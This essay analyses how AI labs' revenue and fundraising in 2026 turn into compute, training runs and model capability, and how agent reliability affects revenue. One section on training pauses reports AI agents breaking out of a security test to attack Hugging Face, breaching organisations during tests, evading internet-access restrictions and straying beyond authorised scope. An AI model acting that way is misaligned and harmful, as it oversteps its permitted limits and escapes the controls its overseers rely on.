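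But 0.8 could also be too low. Investors who bought in at a $380 billion valuation in February already expected revenue to grow a lot, so the price partly reflected the growth that followed. An unexpected rise in sales might move the valuation by more than 0.8% for each 1%, and a rise caused by a more reliable model could well be unexpected. It would help to find an episode in which investors learned something about sales while everything else stayed the same.

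### The fall in October 2026

Anthropic told investors on October 14 that its revenue had grown by 45% in the third quarter (later revised to 47%), after more than doubling in the second. According to CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*, some investors were disappointed, and people at the meeting discussed a valuation of around $1.5 trillion for the coming share sale. Investors had previously expected about $2 trillion.

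Anthropic's valuation fell by a quarter after news of slower growth, but nobody had bought shares at either price, and technology shares were already falling. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, a fund that tracks chipmakers fell for the eighth trading day in a row on October 15, amid worries about inflation and how much AI construction relies on debt. thezvi looked at prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as Anthropic's valuation, and found a drop of only about 4% on the news. He thought traders already knew that Anthropic had been through a difficult period.

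The size of the surprise is also unknown. If investors expected growth of 60%, they expected revenue of $18.6 billion, and the $16.8 billion that Anthropic first reported was 9.5% less. In that case, if the news lowered the valuation by 25%, the elasticity was about 2.6. If it lowered the valuation by 4%, the elasticity was about 0.4.

Investors weren't just extrapolating from the latest quarter. A year of growth at the second quarter's pace would multiply revenue by 37, but at the third quarter's pace only by 4.4, so anyone extrapolating would have cut their forecast by 88%. Most investors must have seen the second quarter as exceptional.

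Three weeks later Anthropic's valuation fell again, for reasons that had little to do with sales. The Nasdaq share index lost more than 5% on November 5, its worst day in 19 months, because traders feared that the Democrats' win in the congressional elections would lead to limits on building data centres. Income Magazine's *Investitorii reduc estimările privind evaluarea Anthropic la listarea pe bursă* reports that some investors then valued Anthropic at $1.0–1.25 trillion. The company's amended prospectus had just raised the third-quarter revenue figure slightly, though it also showed an operating loss. Market sentiment could therefore lower the valuation about as much as the news about growth had, which makes it hard to attribute the October fall to sales.

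### The November share sale

On November 10, Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70–78 each, which would have raised $58–64 billion. Eight days later, about 980 million shares sold at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. That was at least a quarter more than planned, although the accounts that buyers relied on hadn't changed in any important way. The co-founders sold some of these shares, so Anthropic itself received about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times.

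The suppliers' private purchase added $26 billion. Counting the memory maker Micron, which some reports leave out, there were seven buyers. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic said it would use the money from both sales for general purposes, including compute, infrastructure and staff. The banks later sold more shares under an option for strong demand, which brought the total to $119.5 billion, including the co-founders' money.

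Hughes reports in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX* that institutions ordered well over $500 billion of shares and individuals another $115–120 billion. Investors often ask for more shares in a popular sale than they expect to get, so these orders exaggerate the demand. Still, more than half of the institutions that placed orders got nothing, and Anthropic could evidently have raised more than it did. Because the company and its bankers decided how many shares to sell, 1% more revenue might not have changed the amount raised in this sale.

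Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the first day and fell 8.5% on the second, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower*. The company announced no new sales figures on either day.

### OpenAI's autumn round

OpenAI went to investors in the same months, and its attempt went badly.

| 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | $122 billion raised | $852 billion |
| September | $30 billion sought | $1.4 trillion |
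| End of October | about $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| November 6 | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |
| November 12 | $15 billion raised so far | $1.25 trillion |
| Early December | up to $20 billion sought, round still open | $1.25 trillion |

The $15 billion figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The round was still open at that point, though some outlets treated it as finished. On December 2, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was having serious difficulty closing it. Stephan (2026), in *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf*, adds that OpenAI gave investors more time. One adviser to wealthy people said that none of his clients were interested, which had never happened to him with an AI lab's round.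 In March, OpenAI had raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's quarterly revenue growth had sped up from 18% to about 50%, and the company cited the jump in revenue to justify the higher price, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*. If investors mainly followed sales growth, OpenAI should have found it easier to raise money than before, and Anthropic, whose growth had slowed sharply, should have struggled.

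Part of the explanation is that OpenAI's losses still exceeded its revenue, while Anthropic made an adjusted profit. Investors seem to have cared about profitability as well as sales growth. Lenders may too. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, while OpenAI has no rating from a major agency and so pays more to borrow. Revenue that a lab gains by pricing below cost may therefore do little to attract capital.

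OpenAI's valuation rose 47% from March to the autumn, while its quarterly revenue rose about 76% from the first quarter to the third. That implies an elasticity of about 0.7, close to Anthropic's. Yet OpenAI had trouble raising a sixth of what it had raised in March. It had planned a smaller round, as a bridge to its stock market listing, but it got only half of the $30 billion it first wanted. So a high elasticity of valuation to revenue doesn't mean that a lab can raise more money when it sells more.

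The missing $15 billion equals about four months of OpenAI's adjusted losses. Its effect on OpenAI's training depends on how much of the $122 billion from March the company still has.

### Other reasons to invest

Investors in the labs are mostly paying for future revenue. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May made sense only if its revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030. That was seven to ten times its annualized revenue at the time. An investor with enough confidence in AI might accept that forecast regardless of Anthropic's sales this quarter.

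But even investors who are confident in AI have to choose a lab, and those who aren't sure need evidence. Sales are harder to fake than a demonstration, and they show that customers find the model useful enough to pay for. Revenue probably explains the autumn's fundraising better than confidence in AI alone. Both labs had models near the frontier, so confidence in future capability applied to both, but only one could raise as much as it liked.

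Suppliers have a different motive for investing, because they get some of the money back as sales. They provided about a quarter of what Anthropic raised in its last two financings. Quartz (2026) reports that hyperscalers had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion raised in May, and the suppliers' $26 billion in November was a similar share. But in November the suppliers bought non-voting shares at the same price as the public, and other investors had ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling. The suppliers' interest therefore can't explain the price, and Anthropic could have done without their money.

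OpenAI may have depended more on investors of this kind. Rai (2026) reports in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* that a group from the United Arab Emirates was likely to be OpenAI's largest backer in the autumn, and that the deal would give OpenAI first refusal on new computing capacity there. Investment that comes with an offer to rent machines leads more directly to compute than ordinary capital does, but it also depends less on ChatGPT's sales.

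Fear of missing out is harder to test. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI". Dotan, Renbarger and Weber (2025), in *Let it Ride or Abandon Ship*, agreed that buyers were voracious, but thought that Anthropic's revenue growth justified its pending valuation of $170 billion, almost triple the figure from a few months earlier. The two explanations overlap, because fast sales growth makes other investors afraid of missing out. But fear of missing out can't easily explain why investors hesitated over OpenAI at a lower price than it had first asked, since anyone who only wanted a stake in the AI boom could have bought one there.

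The market's general mood also matters in the short run. In November 2025, share prices fell even after Nvidia reported excellent results, and Newcomer's *Markets Shudder Despite Nvidia's Bullish Outlook, Signaling Rising Risk* concluded that the long AI-driven rise was over. Three months later, Anthropic raised $30 billion at twice its September valuation. Companies with strong sales seem able to raise money despite a few bad weeks in the market, but no downturn lasting several years has tested this yet.

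The episodes suggest that sales strongly affect which lab investors choose, and that investors' mood strongly affects the price from week to week. They don't show that investors would have put much less into AI as a whole if both labs had sold less.

### Whether one lab's sales help its rivals

One lab's success could encourage investors to back others. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook said that whatever profit margin Anthropic disclosed would become the benchmark for OpenAI's price. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran described the companies as "connected at the hip" and warned that if one fell, it would drag down the rest.

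The best evidence that investors respond to revenue comes from early October, when OpenAI's reported run rate was corrected from $70 billion to about $50 billion. The correction changed what investors believed about OpenAI's revenue, while its customers and models stayed the same. Asianet Newsable reports that the confusion unsettled chipmakers' shares and the wider Nasdaq. This suggests that beliefs about one lab's sales affect how easily the whole industry can raise money. But markets were already nervous, and the reports don't show how much of the fall was due to the correction.

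The benchmark can also work against a rival. Some investors held off on investing in OpenAI to see how Anthropic priced its shares, according to Rai, and others were tired after years of large AI investments. Stephan quotes an investor in both companies who called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing and said that their valuations shouldn't be within 20% of each other. The valuations were $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion, a gap of 20% of the lower figure.

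Investors seem to have preferred Anthropic, or at least shares they could sell the next day, to OpenAI at the price it wanted. OpenAI still hadn't closed its round two weeks after Anthropic's successful sale, which suggests that the sale hadn't made investors keener on AI labs in general. Anthropic hadn't used up the available money either, because more than $500 billion of orders for its shares went unfilled and OpenAI needed only another $5 billion. Even if nine-tenths of those orders were exaggerated, the rest would have covered OpenAI's gap ten times over.

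This lowers the industry's funding elasticity, but perhaps not by much. If Anthropic's success caused OpenAI's entire $15 billion shortfall from its first target, that offsets about 14% of the $105 billion Anthropic raised in November. The market's slide probably caused part of the shortfall, so the true share should be lower.

### Money that Anthropic hasn't spent

Money from investors speeds up training only if the lab spends it. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and used only $9.4 billion of it. The lab had little time to spend the $95 billion that arrived in February and May. But $9.4 billion is only a fifth of the roughly $46 billion it had raised before then, so the timing doesn't fully explain why so much was left.

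Customers had meanwhile paid Anthropic about $21.3 billion. If one ignores interest and differences in timing, the company had spent about $31 billion in cash since it began, and customers had supplied about 70% of that. Investors' money was essential early on, when sales were tiny, but most of what they invested in 2026 had not yet been spent on chips.

At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.8 billion. The money it received from the November sale and the suppliers' purchase raised that to about $237 billion, not counting the banks' extra shares. That would pay for all of its compute for six years at the third quarter's rate of $9.9 billion a quarter, even with no revenue from customers.

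Anthropic's unspent money may still help it get compute, because a supplier is more willing to build a data centre for a tenant with $237 billion in the bank, and Anthropic's commitments are several times larger than its cash. But extra capital now probably changes Anthropic's plans much less than the same amount would have in 2024. OpenAI loses billions of dollars a month and is more likely to spend what it raises, but investors have become reluctant to fund it.

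Anthropic may also choose to spend more slowly than it could. On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that it would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as necessary to be confident they were safe. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone, so investors may not take Amodei's statement as a promise to train less than competitors.

### How a one-year mistake could bankrupt a lab

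In the interview with Patel, Amodei gave another reason for restraint, which is that data centres take a year or two to reserve and build, so labs must order them before the revenue arrives. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had grown about tenfold each year. At that rate it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A lab that believed in the trend would have to order data centres for $1 trillion of annual revenue while earning $10 billion. Over the five-year contracts he assumed, the order would cost $5 trillion.

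If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company. With growth a year late, it would have $100 billion of revenue and a bill of $1 trillion. Fivefold growth instead of tenfold would give $250 billion. More generally, if a lab expects revenue to multiply by a each year and it multiplies by b, then after h years the order is too large by a factor of

(a/b)^h

If a lab expects sales to grow tenfold a year but they grow fivefold, it will have ordered twice as much computing capacity as it needs after one year and four times as much after two. Sales trends are therefore a less reliable guide to how much to order when data centres take longer to build.

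Amodei was fairly sure that the technology would arrive within a few years, but he doubted that anyone could predict when customers would pay for it. He thought trillions in revenue might take one year, two years or possibly even five to follow. He therefore chose to order enough compute to support hundreds of billions in revenue, and accepted that Anthropic might not be able to serve everyone. A lab that worries about bankruptcy will raise its orders by less than its sales seem to justify, which weakens the loop when sales grow fast.

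In 2026 Anthropic made the opposite mistake and ordered too little compute. Growth of ten times a year would have put its annualised revenue at about $42 billion in the middle of the third quarter, but the actual figure was $68 billion. Anthropic therefore needed the expensive short-term contracts.

Anthropic has enough cash to absorb a moderate overestimate of its revenue. If it ordered $200 billion of compute a year and its revenue reached only $100 billion, its $237 billion in cash would cover the gap for more than two years, leaving aside other costs. In Amodei's example, with revenue of $100 billion and a compute bill of $1 trillion, the same cash would last about three months.

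Overestimating sales is more dangerous for a lab when investors follow sales closely, because a shortfall would leave it needing new capital just when investors had become less willing to provide it. Anthropic therefore has good reason to raise money well before it needs any, and to keep much of it in reserve in case sales don't cover the compute it has already ordered.

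## Whether more money becomes larger training runs and better models

Anthropic takes in a lot of money relative to the cost of a single training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) puts the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $500 million about every three days. A lab in that position can afford a larger run, but it may use the chips for something else or be unable to get enough of them.

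### Most research compute goes to experiments

Before the final training run of a model it will release, a lab tests ideas at smaller scale, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about nine-tenths of it went to this exploratory work and only about $500 million to the final runs of released models.

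The $5 billion total is partly a guess. OpenAI's figures for investors showed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share would fall from 10% to 7%.

The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. Most of it was probably for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that this run used 40,000–100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3 per chip per hour. Those ranges put its cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The 10% figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

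Two much smaller Chinese labs show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without its video models.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail or researchers need time between runs. If experiments kept the chips half as busy as final runs did, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the computation.

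Epoch AI's figures for 2025, published in September 2026, still relied on the 2024 estimate for the split between experiments and final runs. Anthropic doesn't disclose its split.

If a lab divides its research spending as OpenAI does, an extra $1 billion for research adds about $100 million to final training runs and $900 million to everything else, including experiments. The experiments may well contribute more to progress than a bigger run would, because the lab uses them to find better training methods.

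One lab's research also helps other labs. A competitor can learn which ideas worked from publications and rumours, or by training on a leading model's output, and can then skip much of the search. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic's research spending can therefore improve its competitors' models as well as its own. A loop gain estimated from Anthropic's accounts would miss the benefit to competitors, which partly offsets the reasons to think the estimate is too high.

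### A bigger budget and a smaller run

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5, its main model of 2025, probably had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in training methods.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to do tasks well. Labs used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to benefit from much more post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

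In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same overall performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and no more on post-training than before. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from one test to another.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, since post-training a bigger model takes more experiments and more good problems for the model to practise on. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered. So competition for customers may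 have led OpenAI to choose a smaller run while its research budget grew by 80%.

Epoch AI expected the next generation of models to use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon make up a large part of the total. Epoch AI's prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Nvidia's chief executive spoke of plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next.

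OpenAI's final training runs shrank for a year while its budget grew, and then the runs grew again. Over such a short time, the size of a lab's latest run is a poor guide to what its money bought. The size of a run is also getting harder to define. If a lab uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the compute that trained the large model arguably counts toward the small one's total.

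Labs can also improve results by using more compute each time someone runs a model. Bengio and colleagues report that models do substantially better on hard maths and science questions when they reason for longer. Customers who pay by the token fund this computation as they use it, whereas the lab has to pay for a training run in advance. But longer reasoning takes up machines that could have served other customers or run experiments.

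### Chips, memory, power and construction time

A lab with plenty of money still depends on the supply of AI chips. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processors into one unit) limited chip output in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Manufacturers can't expand everything quickly, because a new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted.

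Even so, chip output is growing fast. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and the newer ones were more powerful.

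OpenAI's share of the world's AI chips has grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of that year. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and pass 80% in five.

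After that, the leading labs could grow only about as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year, total spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Data centre construction is another limit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But its researchers predict, in a post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, that no site will be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. This may limit the size of training runs less than the size of individual data centres, because developers are learning to spread a run over several sites.

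Bengio and colleagues conclude that neither energy nor chip manufacturing has to stop the growth of training runs before about 2030. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. (They give two figures for where this could lead by 2030. Their summary says that 125-fold growth is possible, and their main text says that the current trend would give roughly 3,000-fold. The first equals three years of fivefold growth and the second equals five.)

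### How much extra money goes into higher prices

When supply responds slowly, some of the extra money only raises prices. Suppose that chipmakers and data centre owners provide η per cent more compute when the price rises by 1%. Total spending is price times quantity, so a 1% rise in spending is split between the two, and the quantity of compute rises by

η/(1 + η) per cent

If the supply of compute is fixed, its price elasticity (η) is zero and the labs' extra spending buys no additional compute. If η is 1, half of the extra spending buys more compute, and if η is 3, three-quarters does.

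The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. If all labs together tripled their spending, as OpenAI planned to, and paid 30% more per hour, they would get 2.3 times as much compute. That implies a compute elasticity of roughly 0.76.

But AI chips normally become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so prices would probably have fallen without the rush. Allowing for that fall, tripling spending gave the labs only 1.8 times as much compute as they would otherwise have had, an elasticity of 0.52. These figures assume that the labs caused the whole price rise and paid the new price for everything. Other buyers also wanted chips, and labs had signed many of their contracts before prices rose, so the true elasticity may be higher.

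A single lab can get more compute from a given percentage increase in spending than the whole industry can, because its orders raise chip prices less. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026 on a budget about three times as large. If better chips account for a factor of 1.3, the remaining growth is roughly proportional to spending, which implies an elasticity close to 1. But some of OpenAI's new chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

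Anthropic's rental of the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceXAI shifted compute from one frontier lab to another without adding any. The data centre holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, which is about a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and almost half of what SpaceXAI had. But the rent, of up to $15 billion a year, should help SpaceXAI pay for its expansion of Colossus 2.

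### When customers and researchers want the same chips

Anthropic has consistently had more demand than its machines could meet, according to the prospectus passages that Tom's Hardware quotes. When a lab is short of machines, more customer use can slow research before the added revenue pays for any.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 40% as much on serving customers as on research compute. If serving grew by 10% and Anthropic had no new machines, it would have to move about 4% of its research compute to serving. The extra revenue could pay for more machines, but they might take a year or more to arrive. Anthropic seems to have protected its research, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

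OpenAI has faced the same problem. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs and that a run of 10²⁷ calculations would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. Josh You said this "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them for customers and experiments.

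The problem shrinks as a lab's total compute grows. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If each of the 100,000 GPUs that trained Astra did the work of three H100s, they would have made up about a sixth of that total.

Labs are also getting more work out of each chip. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a frontier lab's efficiency improved at the same rate, the same chips could do about 1.8 times as much work for customers after a year, so demand could grow by that much without taking chips away from research.

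Labs can't move some of their serving compute to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may not control the machines that run its models on a cloud company's own platform. Customers on those platforms therefore compete less directly with the lab's researchers for compute. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, so if its sales fell, it could move fewer machines to training than its serving bill suggests.

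### What more compute does for a model

The returns to compute depend on how one measures a model's ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points, according to work that Fogelson and colleagues cite. A lab must therefore keep multiplying its compute to gain points at a steady rate.

The picture is different when AI capability is measured by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this measure to estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate.

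They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, then in the long run

growth of the horizon = γ × (1 + a) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same, and a is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when compute for experiments rises by 1%. If both are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

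In Whitfill and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so γ × (1 + a) is about 1. They estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the horizon grew, so a is also about 1 and γ is about 0.5. A lab that doubled only the compute for its final training run would lengthen the horizon by about 40%. If it also doubled the compute for its experiments, the horizon would eventually double.

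To test their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same. If the model is right, the horizon should rise with compute at the same proportional rate in both families. After the researchers allowed each family its own starting level on each test, a single rate accounted for 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% when they corrected for the larger models having too little training data for their size. The comparison covered only two families, though, and the gains levelled off a little among the largest models. The researchers don't consider the test decisive.

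The estimate of 1 could be too high because compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress in the model, and researchers presumably matter too. If compute for experiments accounts for half of the progress in algorithms, 1% more research compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.75%. If it accounts for none, the horizon lengthens by 0.5%. But a lab with more money can also hire more researchers, and then the result could again be close to 1.

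More recent data suggests the estimate could be too low. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew only fourfold a year. If compute explained all of the horizon's growth, the elasticity would be about 2. It is more likely that reinforcement learning lengthened the horizon more than compute alone would have, and that the steady relationship Whitfill and colleagues relied on no longer holds.

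### If investment stalls

Bengio and colleagues write that if AI investment doesn't bring in revenue, companies may sharply cut spending, and further progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Training compute grows fivefold each year, so algorithms supply between 30% and 53% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, models would improve at a third to a half of their present pace.

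The real slowdown would probably be greater because experiments need compute too, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. Better hardware would make up for only a little of the lost spending. The interim safety report found that chips had improved by about 30% a year in price and energy efficiency, apart from some larger one-off gains, while training compute had grown about fourfold a year. However, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years even if annual spending stayed flat, because labs would add new machines faster than old ones wore out.

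Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delay using OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, an agent that succeeds at a month-long task half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would have on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that standard later, so more of the progress towards it happens after growth in compute has slowed. Customers who need dependable agents would therefore lose the most from a fall in investment. The predicted years are probably out of date, since the length of task that agents can complete has grown much faster than the researchers assumed.

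### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, when neither was short of money. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

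OpenAI also made Astra's release depend on new safeguards. A press report from late August, collected in *GPT 6*, warned that even a short disruption could affect what investors expected the company to earn. OpenAI began releasing the model on September 3.

A second stoppage at OpenAI was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI announced that it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The August hold on its largest run clearly ended, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has resumed everything it stopped in September.

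Another $1 billion from customers does not speed up a training run that a lab has paused for safety reasons. The lab can use the machines for other research or for customers, so the money isn't all wasted. The August pauses were also short, and two weeks is only about 4% of a year. But these cases show another way reliability can affect the pace of AI. If OpenAI's agents had stayed within their instructions, the company could have continued training without any extra revenue.

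OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI had already paid to train the model but couldn't sell it because of this problem.

### How wide the ranges are

For one lab that orders a year or more ahead, the compute elasticity is probably close to 1. For all labs together, it seems to be between 0.5 and 0.8, based on prices in early 2026. The figure for all labs is lower over a few months, because suppliers can do little except rent out existing machines, and it could approach 1 over several years if suppliers build enough factories and data centres.

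The sales elasticity is much less certain. It combines the effect of research compute on a model with the effect of a better model on revenue. The first effect, measured by the time horizon, could be from 0.5 to 2, with 0.75–1 best supported. The evidence on compute doesn't provide an estimate of the second. The sales elasticity is also between 0.5 and 2 if revenue rises in proportion to the horizon, but between 0.25 and 1 if doubling the horizon raises revenue by only 41%. The value of better models to customers is therefore more uncertain than whether labs can turn money into compute.

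## How much reliability adds to revenue

A model becomes worth more to a customer if it can do harder work, or if it fails less often at work it could already do. Reliability research mostly aims to reduce failures. Reducing them could be worth a lot, because a single mistake can ruin a long task and an agent has many chances to make one.

Take a task of 20 steps and an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent completes the whole task with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the figure is 82%. The customer sees a tool that usually fails become one that usually works, although each step improved by only four percentage points. (Four points makes the improvement sound easy. The agent has to make a fifth as many errors.)

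The jump from 36% to 82% probably overstates what the same improvement does for real work, because real agents correct some of their own mistakes and their errors cluster. An agent that repaired half of its mistakes would complete 60% of tasks at the lower per-step success rate and 90% at the higher one, a 1.5-fold increase instead of 2.3-fold. If errors were so clustered that one task in twenty went wrong at every step and the others had no errors, 95% of steps would succeed, and so would 95% of tasks.

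### When it pays to hand over a task

Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds, V the value of a success, L the loss from a failure and c the cost of checking the result. Handing over the task pays when

pV − (1 − p)L − c > 0, or p > (L + c)/(V + L)

With V = $50, L = $100 and c = $5, the agent must succeed more than 70% of the time to be worth using. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step agent loses its user about $51 per task. At 99%, it earns her about $18. The break-even point is 98.2% per step, so improving from 95% to 98.2% adds no revenue from this customer, but a small improvement beyond that makes it worthwhile for her to give the agent the whole job.

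How much reliability a task needs depends heavily on what a failure costs. The table keeps V at $50 and c at $5.

| Loss from a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| $10 | 25% |
| $100 | 70% |
| $1,000 | 95.7% |
| $10,000 | 99.6% |

A small gain in reliability opens a large market only if many tasks require slightly more reliability than agents already have. If customers' requirements were spread evenly, each extra percentage point of success would bring in about as much work as the last one, and revenue would rise smoothly.

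*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds the same sudden switch in a more careful model. A worker chooses how often to give a task to an AI system and how hard to check its output. Her benefit rises or falls in proportion to how often she delegates, so her best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change in her ability or the AI's can switch her from one to the other. But the model covers only one worker and one kind of task. A large firm has many of both, each with its own tipping point, so its spending would probably change more gradually.

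### Checking, blame and rare disasters

Cheap, effective checking can substitute for reliability, but the formula leaves this out. It assumes the customer pays $5 to check the work and still suffers the full loss from every failure. If her check caught 80% of failures before they did any harm, she could use an agent that succeeds only 36% of the time.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that early AI sales were concentrated in chatbots and image generators because people can judge an answer or a picture quickly and at little cost. Longer and more complex tasks need scarce experts to check them, and for some tasks the checking costs more than it is worth. Reliability should matter more for these tasks. However, the paper also predicts that pressure to cut costs will lead firms to use agents without checking their work, in which case unreliable models would sell too.

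The formula also assumes that whoever hands over the task bears the loss. Huang and colleagues give an example, with invented numbers, in which a worker hands a task to an AI system and her employer bears a loss too. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so leaving the task to the AI unchecked gives her 1.4 less on average than doing it herself, before counting her effort. If the task would take more than 1.4 worth of effort, and she is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes, it makes sense for her to hand it over. Her employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so it gets 2.6 less on average. The employer counts only 30% of the effort she saves, and that effort is at most 5, so the saving is worth no more than 1.5 to the employer, which ends up worse off. An AI company would still make the sale, at least until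 the employer noticed.

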